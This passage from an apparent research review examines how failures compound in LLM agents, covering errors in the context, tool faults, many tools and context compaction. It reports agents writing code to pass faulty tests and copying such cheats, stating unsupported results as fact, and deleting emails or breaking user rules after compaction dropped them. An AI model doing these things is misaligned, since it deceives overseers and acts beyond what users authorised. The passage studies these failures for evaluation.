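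The second row assumes that run lengths follow an exponential distribution with the same average, which overstates how much the lengths of real software runs vary. Under this assumption, the two-state model fits the software data even if all runs are equally difficult. For computer use, the model still predicts too few runs without a wrong step, so some runs must be more error-prone than others from the start. Computer-use runs with at least one wrong step had 7.5 on average, while the model predicts about four for a run of average length.

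Even a perfect fit would not show that one mistake caused the next. An agent may make several mistakes in a row because it has reached a hard part of the task, and the labels would look the same. To establish a cause, an experimenter has to introduce the mistake deliberately.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model gets worse at a step as a task goes on, using a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even if the earlier total was wrong, so a drop in accuracy means that the model has become worse at the step itself.

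Accuracy dropped as the turns went on. The likely causes were the growing length of the context and the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history had no errors, any drop since the first turn had to come from length. Since the length stayed the same when they raised the share of errors, any further drop had to come from the errors.

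Both effects appeared. Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer, and the largest, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the history filled with errors. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it happens because language models learn to produce a likely continuation of the preceding text, and another wrong answer is likely to follow a series of wrong ones.

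Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to do it. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to write out its working or check its earlier answers did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or the models may have worked out each turn afresh. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Dropping old turns from the context also helped, but an agent can do that only when it no longer needs anything in them.

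### Later tests of reasoning models

Later work suggests the result about reasoning is narrower than it first seemed. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reasoning models to check one or two wrong draft solutions to a problem and then solve it themselves. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. On such questions from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, Qwen3-8B scored 61.7% without a draft, 27.8% with one wrong draft and 17.2% with two. Qwen3-8B is from the same model family that had seemed immune in the running-total task.

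Many of the models did worse even when the prompt labeled the draft as wrong. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions to a number puzzle and found that attempts made after seeing the wrong draft resembled it more than fresh attempts did.

The two studies probably differ because the old errors relate differently to the new step. In the running-total task, a model can ignore all its earlier answers except the last total when it does the next addition. In the second study, the wrong draft is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve, and the model is instructed to read it. An agent that tries again after spending ten steps on a failed repair is closer to the second case, although its failed attempts are its own, while the drafts came from other models.

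Frontier models were much less affected. With one wrong draft, GPT-5's score fell by at most about six points on hard problems from four maths contests, and it rose by a point on one of the contests. Cheng and colleagues tested the proprietary models only on maths.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports average losses of 10% to 62% when earlier mistakes are in the context. Models often repeated those wrong answers, even though the experimenters had picked them at random from the available choices. Models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, including wrong ones, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on an agent's confidence.

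None of these experiments involves an agent that uses tools. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a design that could extend the idea to such agents. The experimenters intercept an agent's first tool call, replace one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London, and let the agent continue from the result. Comparing these runs with untouched runs of the same tasks would measure how much a single wrong call contributes to later errors. Because the tasks are the same, the tendency of hard tasks to produce more errors would not distort the comparison.

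There is good evidence that errors in the context can cause further errors, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. But there is no good estimate of how much of the jump in real agent runs this effect explains. Sinha and colleagues raised the share of errors in the history as high as 100%, while 4% to 11% of steps were wrong in the runs Rahman and colleagues studied. Some of the jump must come from corrupted state and task difficulty.

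### Feedback from the environment

Whether an agent recovers seems to depend less on noticing its mistake than on what happens around it. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases and still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but solved the task only 19% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software project usually comes with tests, which expose mistakes the agent missed and confirm its repairs. A terminal prints an error when a command fails, but often doesn't show whether the finished work is what the user asked for. The sales agent also lacks this feedback, because its database returns the inflated total without an error.

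This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than the two percentages suggest. The study's counts also imply how often agents solved the task when no step was marked as wrong:

| Task solved | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a marked mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Runs without one | about 76% | about 51% |

Nearly half of the gap between the domains exists before an agent makes a mistake, so the computer-use tasks were probably harder. A marked mistake lowered a software agent's success by only about four points. Good tests could explain this small drop, but so could mistakes that were minor. Rahman and colleagues call their results on recovery and differences between domains directional.

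Within each domain, agents recovered about as often whether or not they noticed the mistake. Software agents recovered 76% of the time in both cases, and computer-use agents recovered 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they did not. Agents that noticed had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

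The first visible sign of trouble may come too late for the agent to recover. In the terminal runs studied in *Failure as a Process*, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 in half of the failed runs. Half had passed the point of no return by about step 12, but only around step 16 had half shown a visible sign of trouble. The annotators identified the point of no return in hindsight, as the step after which the agent never got back on course, so a better agent might have recovered even after that step.

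Deliberately introducing faults gives clearer evidence than comparing domains. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports on simulated hardware faults that corrupted a model's output in the middle of a task. Qwen3.6-27B still completed the task in 24.4% of the runs with a malformed tool call, but in none of the runs where it repeated a single token until it hit the output limit. After a malformed call, the agent at least gets a result to react to and can try again.

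The same model can also recover at very different rates in different settings. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) used a language model to judge runs by Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks. The agent corrected all of its errors in 18.0% of the runs with errors on BFCL-v3, but in only 3.4% of those on τ²-bench. Feedback may not be the cause here either, because the agent had more to correct on τ²-bench, where it made errors on 29% of its steps, compared with 16% on BFCL-v3.

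Agents also fail to use feedback they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier checking gyms noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

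Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 of the runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the underlying error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. This result overstates how poorly agents recover, because the sample contains only failed runs and so excludes any team that corrected its error and succeeded. A language model made all the annotations, and no human checked its consistency.

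### Spread between agents

When several agents share a task, one agent's mistake reaches the others as an ordinary message, which they have even less reason to doubt than a tool's output. MAST, a widely used classification of failures in teams of agents, covers some of these cases. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes its 14 failure types, which fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. The classification is based on more than 1,600 logs.

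These types describe symptoms, and the same symptom can have many causes. Wang, Wen and colleagues labeled 44 of their runs "incorrect verification". The trouble began with a wrong decision in 16 of these, a made-up fact in another 16, a garbled handover in six, a misread result in four and a faulty task description in two. Telling the verifier to be more careful would not help much if it had received the wrong task. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the question, which the team then answered.

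An agent that receives an error can also weaken or correct it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions through six arrangements of agents, including chains, debates and votes, with and without a planted error. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, and combined these measurements to predict the effect on the final answer. The predicted and actual effects had an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored how the agents were arranged. It may therefore be possible to estimate how far errors will spread by testing agents one at a time, though the study used Qwen models answering questions, not agents changing files or databases.

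Bad conduct can spread in the same way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, and no correct program could pass it. The agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to fit the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

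Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code. Among agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Because Vaid controlled what many of the agents saw, this is much stronger evidence of causation than a series of wrong steps in an ordinary log. The agents were also doing more than copying an error, because the cheat gave them a way to pass a test that they could not pass honestly.

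Agents can still copy a cheat after it has been caught. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record cheated anyway. An overseer who flags bad work also needs to keep other agents from reading it.

Models differed greatly, so a team's risk depends heavily on which one it runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

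Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Cheating started on its own in one experiment, where 33% of agents cheated in the first round with an empty record. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing in the network was labelled "accepted". The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

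## Testing what more tools do to an agent's failures

Suppose the sales agent goes from four tools to forty. It has to choose between tools that look alike, and their descriptions take up room in its context. It can read from more sources, some of which may be wrong, and take more irreversible actions, such as emailing the report to customers. Some of the new tools may also help it catch its own mistakes. A test that only compares success rates with four and forty tools combines these effects, so it could show no change even if several of them are large.

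### Choosing among similar tools

Most studies of tool count look at whether the model picks the right tool. *HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 500 requests, each with one correct tool hidden among others from a pool of about 2,800. When the number of tools rose from 10 to 100, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 88.2% for GPT-4o-mini, from 97.8% to 88.6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and from 98.4% to 88.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini scored 87.4% with 500 tools and 65% with 2,000. All three are small models that their makers have since replaced. Some of the requests were deliberately vague, so a few of the choices marked wrong may have been reasonable.

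*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a study of Alibaba Cloud's tools, reports a similar fall on a public benchmark, from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640.

Other models lost much less. *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added distractor tools for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-235B and found only a slight decline. DeepSeek-V3.2 did a little better with 20 tools than with 10. These models are larger and newer than the three in HumanMCP, though they also have successors. The score also required the right inputs in the right order, so an agent could lose points for reasons unrelated to the number of tools.

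Similarity between the tools probably matters more than their number. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reaches this conclusion about skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent selects much as it selects tools. Experiments can easily confuse the effects of similarity and number, because adding tools at random also adds similar ones. If five of 2,800 tools closely resemble the right one, a random list of 10 has less than a 2% chance of including any of them, while a random list of 2,000 includes three or four on average.

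*EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of earth-science tasks, shows that similar tools also cause problems after an agent has chosen one. Agents started with six general tools, including search and Python, and the experimenters then added specialist tools without changing the tasks. With all 170 tools, agents scored 9.80 points lower and used 19% more tokens. But the score did not fall steadily as tools were added, so a simple limit on how many tools an agent can handle does not explain the loss. Many of the added tools did the same analysis in similar ways, but with different assumptions about units or averaging. Agents lost track of why they had picked a tool and combined results that were not comparable.

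### Longer and shorter lists

An agent with a large catalogue usually sees only part of it. A search program called a retriever ranks the tools by how well they match the request and shows the model the top few. The agent gets the right tool only if that tool is on the list and the model picks it, so the chance of success is

P(on the list) × P(picked, if on the list).

A longer list raises the first number and tends to lower the second. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measured both with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 120 requests and a catalogue of 370 functions. The model had to pick exactly one function from the list:

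| Functions shown | Right one on the list | Model picks it, if on the list | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average, more for harder requests | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The retriever ranked the right function first for 78 of the requests, which are the ones a list of one gets right. A list of five included the right function for another 23 requests, and the model picked it for 14 of them. But the extra options also caused it to pick a wrong function for four of the original 78, so the net gain was ten requests.

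Whether shortening the tool list helps depends on the retriever. In the HumanMCP tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 65% accurate when choosing from 2,000 tools. A good retriever that cut the list to ten raised accuracy to 76%, while a poor one lowered it to 59% because it left the right tool off the list 39% of the time.

Longer tool lists also take up more context. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) puts a tool description at roughly 200 tokens, so 100 tools use 20,000 tokens before the model reads the request. Real descriptions can be much longer. In an example the paper cites from Anthropic, 58 tools took about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 1,000 each. In the Alibaba study, a catalogue of 752 tools was too large for the context window.

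A report that the right tool was "on the list 99% of the time" may mean very little. If three tools in a catalogue of 60 would do the job, a random list of 50 includes at least one of them more than 99% of the time. An evaluator should ask for the list length and catalogue size along with the percentage.

### Bad data, permanent actions and useful checks

If an agent consults ten sources and each has a 2% chance of returning a wrong value, the chance of at least one wrong value is 18%. This chance depends on the number of sources the agent uses, not the number it has access to. A second source can also reveal an error in the first, as the finance dashboard could have done for the sales agent.

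The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. An agent with only a shell can delete a database, while one with forty read-only tools cannot. It is more useful to count the tools whose effects nobody can reverse and the actions agents take with them, even in runs that pass. Faults make these tools riskier. An agent can safely retry a database query that times out, but if a payment goes through and its confirmation times out, retrying pays the bill twice.

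Tools can also make an agent more reliable by giving it feedback, as test suites seem to do for software agents. Even a tool that isn't designed to check the agent's work can help. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, the agents that recovered from malformed tool calls did so by noticing that the change they wanted had not happened or by comparing the call with the tool's specification.

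But access to tools does not guarantee useful feedback. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared ways of turning plain-language questions into queries about program code. Qwen 2.5 72B got 58.3% right when it filled in a fixed form that ordinary software turned into a query, and 25.0% right when it worked in a loop with five analysis tools. The loop used about eight times as many tokens. Narasimhan tested only older open models, and the comparison was somewhat unfair to the loop because it matched the loop's written answer against the raw output of the correct query. The tools also returned data without showing whether the agent had asked the right question, whereas a test suite would have shown this.

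### Faults in a catalogue of 1,665 tools

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when tools in a large catalogue break. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. Of the tools, 185 work properly, 925 are unreliable versions of those 185 with descriptions that mention the problem, and 555 are stand-ins used in the fault tests.

In a typical task, the agent gets the number of a delivery attempt and has to find the account that paid for the order. No single tool does this, so the agent has to use at least five in sequence to get from the delivery to the order, then through records such as returns and refunds to the payment. It cannot see the tool catalogue, so it searches by describing the information it has, the information it wants, or both. Each search returns up to 30 tools, and the agent has 100 turns to finish the task.

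Without added faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.06% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.08% and GPT-5.4 51.90%. Qwen3-8B solved 85.95% of test tasks that needed only one tool from this catalogue but none of the full tasks, so finding a single tool was not the main difficulty. In failed runs, agents had already found a useful tool in 78.0% of the cases where they called an unhelpful one. They tended to use tools from their latest searches, even when an earlier search had found a better one.

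For the fault tests, the benchmark replaces some of the tools a solution could use with faulty ones, always leaving at least one route to solving the task. When only one route remained, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.90% to around 30%. It fell to 11.36% when that route was the longest one available, so this figure reflects the extra steps as well as the faults. Liu and colleagues also told agents that were about to submit a wrong answer to keep exploring, up to five times per task. This helped only slightly, with most models gaining less than five points.

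To compare the kinds of fault, they kept the same tools blocked and changed only how the replacements behaved. Silent wrong outputs led to the lowest accuracy for every model in the comparison. The table shows how agents handled each kind. The last column gives the share of all tool calls that the benchmark rejected because an input came from an unreliable tool:

| Kind of fault | Example | What agents did with it | Calls rejected |
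|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | "Endpoint unavailable" | Never passed the message on to another tool, but sometimes searched for the next tool as if the call had worked | 9.67% |
| Silent wrong output | A refund status of "tuna" | Passed the value on to another tool in 42.2% of cases (55.9% for GPT-5.4) | 11.99% |
| Misleading substitute | A tool for order status in place of one for refund status | Rarely called it; such tools made up at most 3% of the faulty ones any model called | 9.89% |

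The rejection rates differ by only about two points because the 925 unreliable tools were present in every condition. The reuse of wrong values is the clearer result.

One GPT-5.4 run contains both an error message and a silent fault. The agent had found the right payment method and needed the account number. The first tool returned an error, so the agent sensibly tried another with almost the same name. The second tool returned "aaabbbundefined" with no error message, and the agent submitted that string as the account number.

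Many of the silent faults in this benchmark are just as absurd, so a believable wrong value might do more harm. The benchmark also rejects any call that uses a bad value, which gives agents a hint that many real systems would not. A real database, for example, would accept the wrong customer's account number.

GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B also ended their failed runs differently. GPT-5.4 usually reported that it could not find the answer (77.3% of failures without added faults, 80.6% with them), while Llama usually gave a wrong value (81.7% and 71.7%). Someone who reads only the final message would therefore catch most of GPT-5.4's failures but miss most of Llama's.

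Liu and colleagues kept the catalogue the same size throughout, so their results show how agents cope with faults in a large catalogue but not whether a smaller one would be safer.

### Error messages and plausible wrong values

An agent can react to an error message, and a monitor can search the log for it, but a plausible wrong value gives neither a reason to stop. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this difference with six models on 24 tasks involving files, share trading, travel bookings and similar systems. In each faulty run, one tool call timed out, failed because the tool had been removed or an input renamed, or returned an altered value in the usual format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

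Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an error message and 58.8% of those with an altered value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no added fault, partly because these systems produce errors of their own. An error message therefore raised the rate by about 65 percentage points, and an altered value by 32. Asking agents in the prompt to check each result made no difference.

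The altered values did not clearly reduce recovery in this study, but the recovery measure would miss much of the harm. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if files, bookings and other records ended up as they did in a run without faults. An agent that read a wrong account balance and repeated it to the user would still count as recovered. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state just 63.3% of the time, and a missing tool was the only fault that lowered recovery clearly below that, to 39.9%.

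In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents 2,100 times with nine types of fault and graded their answers. They counted a run as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. This happened in 38.3% of runs where a tool was set to return incomplete data. When the agent lacked permission to read a file, it happened in 15.3% of runs, and in 78.1% the agent admitted failure or gave no result. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a table, added them up correctly and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the true $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this kind of error because the agent invented nothing.

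The faults in these comparisons differ in more than whether they produce an error message, so Kaynar and colleagues kept the faulty call the same and changed only what it returned. Misleading partial data still led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, far more often than a refusal did. Fabrication also differed by model, occurring in 5.5% of all faulty runs with DeepSeek-V4 and 25.9% with Llama 3.1 8B. The type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%, so most of the variation came from something else.

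*AgentCheck* (2026) found the same pattern with five agent set-ups. On average, they passed 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned poor data. Most of the agents in these studies used small or older models, so the size of the gap for the best current models is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether reasoning helps. Agents fabricated 8.3 points more often when Kaynar and colleagues removed their written reasoning. But Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families, though they changed their plans more often.

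Monitors can miss the same errors that agents miss. Kaynar and colleagues added a stronger model that reviewed each step once an error had appeared, along with software that compared the final answer with the tools' outputs. Together these cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. But incomplete data don't produce an error, so the review would not start, and $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received, so the software would not flag it. To catch that mistake, the monitor needs information from another source, such as the number of rows in the full table.

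### A test on the sales agent

The sales agent shows how to test these effects separately. Its task is to report third-quarter sales by region, and the correct total is $960,000. It starts with four tools: a query tool, a second query tool connected to a backup database, the finance dashboard and a tool that saves the report. The tester keeps the task, model and instructions the same, runs each set-up 50 times and changes only the tools. The results here are invented to show how to read them:

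| Set-up | Correct reports out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Four tools | 45 |
| Four tools, plus the descriptions of 36 others that the agent cannot call | 44 |
| Four tools and 36 unrelated ones | 43 |
| Four tools and 36 similar ones, such as searches of archived or forecast sales | 31 |

The added tool descriptions should be equally long in every set-up. All the added tools work and none can change anything, so bad data and permanent actions can't affect the results yet. Differences of one or two runs could easily be due to chance. Only the similar tools clearly harmed the agent's performance, so this agent needs fewer similar tools or better descriptions, and shortening the text would not help much.

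Next, the tester goes back to the four tools and interferes with the query that adds up sales by region. In one version, the query returns an error. In another, it returns a figure for the northern region that is $60,000 too high. In a third, the tester replaces the query tool with one that adds up shipments and is clearly described as doing so. The fault persists if the agent tries again, since otherwise a retry would fix it. The backup database still works, so the agent can always recover.

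| Fault | Agent reports a problem | Correct report | Agent stops and explains | Wrong report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Error message | 49 | 41 | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong value | 14 | 10 | 2 | 38 |
| Substitute tool | 32 | 28 | 5 | 17 |

The agent reported a problem in 14 of the runs with the wrong value. It also reported a problem in five runs where nothing was wrong, so the fault probably accounts for only about nine of the 14 reports. In at least two of the 14 runs, the agent noticed something and still delivered a wrong report. Whoever judges whether the agent noticed should not know which runs contained a fault.

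The tester also has to confirm that each fault took effect. In Kraishan's experiment, the missing-tool fault occurred in only 71% of the runs meant to include it, because in the others the agent never called that tool. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, 84 of the 307 partial-data faults that occurred changed nothing, often because the result was too short to cut.

*SSCBench* (2026) points out that runs with the same fault and the same outcome can differ in what the agent had a chance to see. Suppose that in 30 of the 38 wrong reports the agent never opened the finance dashboard, and in the other eight it saw the correct total and ignored it. Requiring the agent to compare its total with the dashboard might fix many of the 30, but would fix none of the eight.

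Repeating the fault tests with all forty tools would show whether a larger catalogue makes faults harder to notice. The tester can then add an email tool that records messages without sending them, and count how many wrong reports would have gone out. The tester should also run a version that records the message but returns a timeout, to see how often the agent sends the same report twice.

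## Testing what a longer context does to an agent's failures

Suppose the sales agent's user starts by writing "don't email the report to anyone until I've approved it", and two hundred steps later the agent emails it to every regional manager without approval. As with the instruction to leave out deleted orders, the rule may have faded (it was still in the context but no longer affected the agent), or compaction may have deleted it. A well-timed reminder might fix the first problem, but the second requires changing how the harness shortens the history.

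If the rule is missing from the text the model had when it called the email tool, a reviewer can work back through the summaries to find the first one without it. A full transcript can mislead the reviewer because it still contains the user's first message long after the model lost access to it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends that the harness record which rules each compaction kept and dropped, with a pointer to the full history. A summary can also lose only part of a rule. If it turns the instruction into "email the report once it's approved", the agent may take its own checks as approval, and a search for the word "approved" would not reveal the problem.

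### Instructions that fade without being deleted

Zhao's arithmetic experiments showed that a longer prompt can lower accuracy even when it still contains everything the model needs. In Serval's ledger test, Qwen3-8B had to number 400 records and spot any code it had already seen. Its chance of a first mistake in spotting repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second half.

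The model missed more of the repeats that came from further back. It missed about 5% of those from 5 or 40 steps back, and that rate did not rise in the second half, but it missed 28 of the 160 (17.5%) from 150 or 300 steps back. It also reported new codes as repeats more often later on, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. Irrelevant text did more damage, and the model lost count in all 20 runs when Serval added a block of it before every step.

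None of these prompts exceeded 25,000 tokens, well within the model's window, so an agent may not use everything in its context window even when the window is half empty. But the test covered only one small model on an artificial task. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites work by Gamage in which agents broke prohibitions more often as conversations grew, even without compaction. There is much more evidence about what happens when compaction deletes rules.

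### How compaction works

After each turn, the harness checks whether the number of tokens in the context has reached a threshold, often 90% to 95% of the context window. If it has, the harness prompts the model to summarise the work so far. The harness then discards the history and starts a fresh context with the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever set up the agent), the summary and a message telling the agent to continue.

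The next compaction works from that summary plus whatever the agent has done since, so a rule missing from the first summary is usually missing from later ones too.

In October, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of compaction in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They ran four models in one harness, OpenCode, on three benchmarks and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce a machine-learning paper, ProgramBench asks it to rebuild a program without seeing its code, and PostTrainBench asks it to train a small language model. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models compacted an average of 15 and 28 times per run. At the highest, no model averaged more than about two compactions per run.

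Changing the compaction threshold barely affected scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely compacted at any setting, so its results provide little evidence about the threshold's effect.

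The flat scores are reassuring, but they don't show that compaction and long contexts are both harmless. Raising the threshold gives the agent fewer summaries and a longer context, so a drop in harm from summaries could offset a rise in harm from the longer context. The samples were also small, with three papers and two runs per paper at each setting.

Other ways of compacting did no better than the ordinary summary, including saving the full history to a file that the agent could reopen. When a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, Opus 4.6's score on PaperBench did not clearly change, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.59 to 0.43. A team that switches to a cheaper summariser therefore needs to repeat its tests with the agent it uses.

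### Rules missing from the summaries

ProgramBench also has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write its own implementation. These rules appear only in the first message. Salle and colleagues used a language model to check whether each summary still contained them:

| Model | Rules missing from an average summary, out of 3 | Summaries with all three missing |
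|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The three models' summaries were missing an average of 0.92 rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. One of the researchers also labelled 110 summaries by hand. Where these labels disagreed with the language model's, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

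Part of the rise comes from the mix of models. Opus compacted less often, so most of the late summaries came from the GPT models, which drop more rules. But the mix can't explain the whole rise. If each model dropped its average number of rules at every compaction, and all three contributed equally to the first compactions, the first summaries would be missing 1.67 rules on average instead of the observed 0.92.

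It is unclear whether the missing rules led to more cheating. Agents that cheated began before their first compaction, so a lost rule can't be why they started. Salle and colleagues point out that the cheating could instead explain the missing rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it into its notes.

The benchmark score doesn't reflect these losses. ProgramBench tests the finished program, and the agent's progress is saved in files that it can reread after each compaction. The goal never changes, and no user adds instructions. The rules are almost the only information that exists only in the context, and an agent can pass every test without them. Agents that compact their context can do much worse on tasks that depend on the rest of it. Salle and colleagues cite one such agent, built on GPT-5, that scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark but 0.1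 on a task whose answer depends on nearly every line of the input.

They then looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of the instructions, losing 6% of those about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost instruction about what to build from its own half-finished code, but an instruction like "Don't touch the login page" leaves no trace there, because the agent obeys it by leaving the page unchanged.

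### When a lost rule changes what the agent does

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this in August with an email inbox. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

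The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept the rule requiring approval in 25 sessions, and only two of those ended in deletions (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 in which the summary lost it (37%). Comparing the sessions before and after compaction isn't entirely fair, because the agent received the instruction to continue only after compaction. In a cleaner comparison, starting from the same summary and the same inbox, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13 when the first message after compaction repeated the rule.

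In the remaining 13 sessions, the agent broke the rule just after reading it. The summaries may be part of the reason. One summary, for example, dropped the rule and changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

Chen's June study covers seven models and nine rules. Each session gives the agent a rule, continues with ordinary work and ends with a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule. No agent broke the rule when it was in the context. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. In a separate test, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds of compaction.

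Violations rose most for arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 limit on purchases, where compaction raised them from zero to 50%. Violations of safety rules, such as a ban on reading private login keys, rose to only 6%, because models often refuse to do such things even without a rule. An evaluator who tests only obvious safety rules could therefore wrongly conclude that compaction is harmless.

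Chen also tested whether the missing rule caused the failures. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when it worked from a summary without the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The model also obeyed the rule in a full, uncompacted context, so length alone did not cause the failures. But that context was only 5,900 tokens long, so the test provides little evidence about whether a rule's influence fades in the much longer contexts where agents normally compact.

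In another experiment, three models worked from one another's summaries. DeepSeek broke the rules in 93% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 13% when it used GLM's. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. This slightly overstates the result, because Claude broke the rules in 33% of runs when it used DeepSeek's summaries, far less often than DeepSeek did, though each figure comes from only 15 runs.

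### Why the studies report such different losses

The share of rules that survive a single compaction ranges from less than a fifth to more than four-fifths:

| Study | Models that wrote the summaries | What they summarised | Instructions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | Models used in Claude Code | Real coding sessions | Everything the user required, including features | 81% |
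| Salle and colleagues, first compaction on ProgramBench | Three frontier models | At least 160,000 tokens of the agent's own work | Three bans | 69% |
| Chen, recheck of 81 runs | Seven models in the main study, several of them small | A short session, cut to a tight word limit | Company policies and safety rules | 22% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Mostly open-weight models, plus GPT-5.4-mini | 100,000 tokens or more, often from several conversations joined together | Rules about how to work, stated once at the start | 17% |

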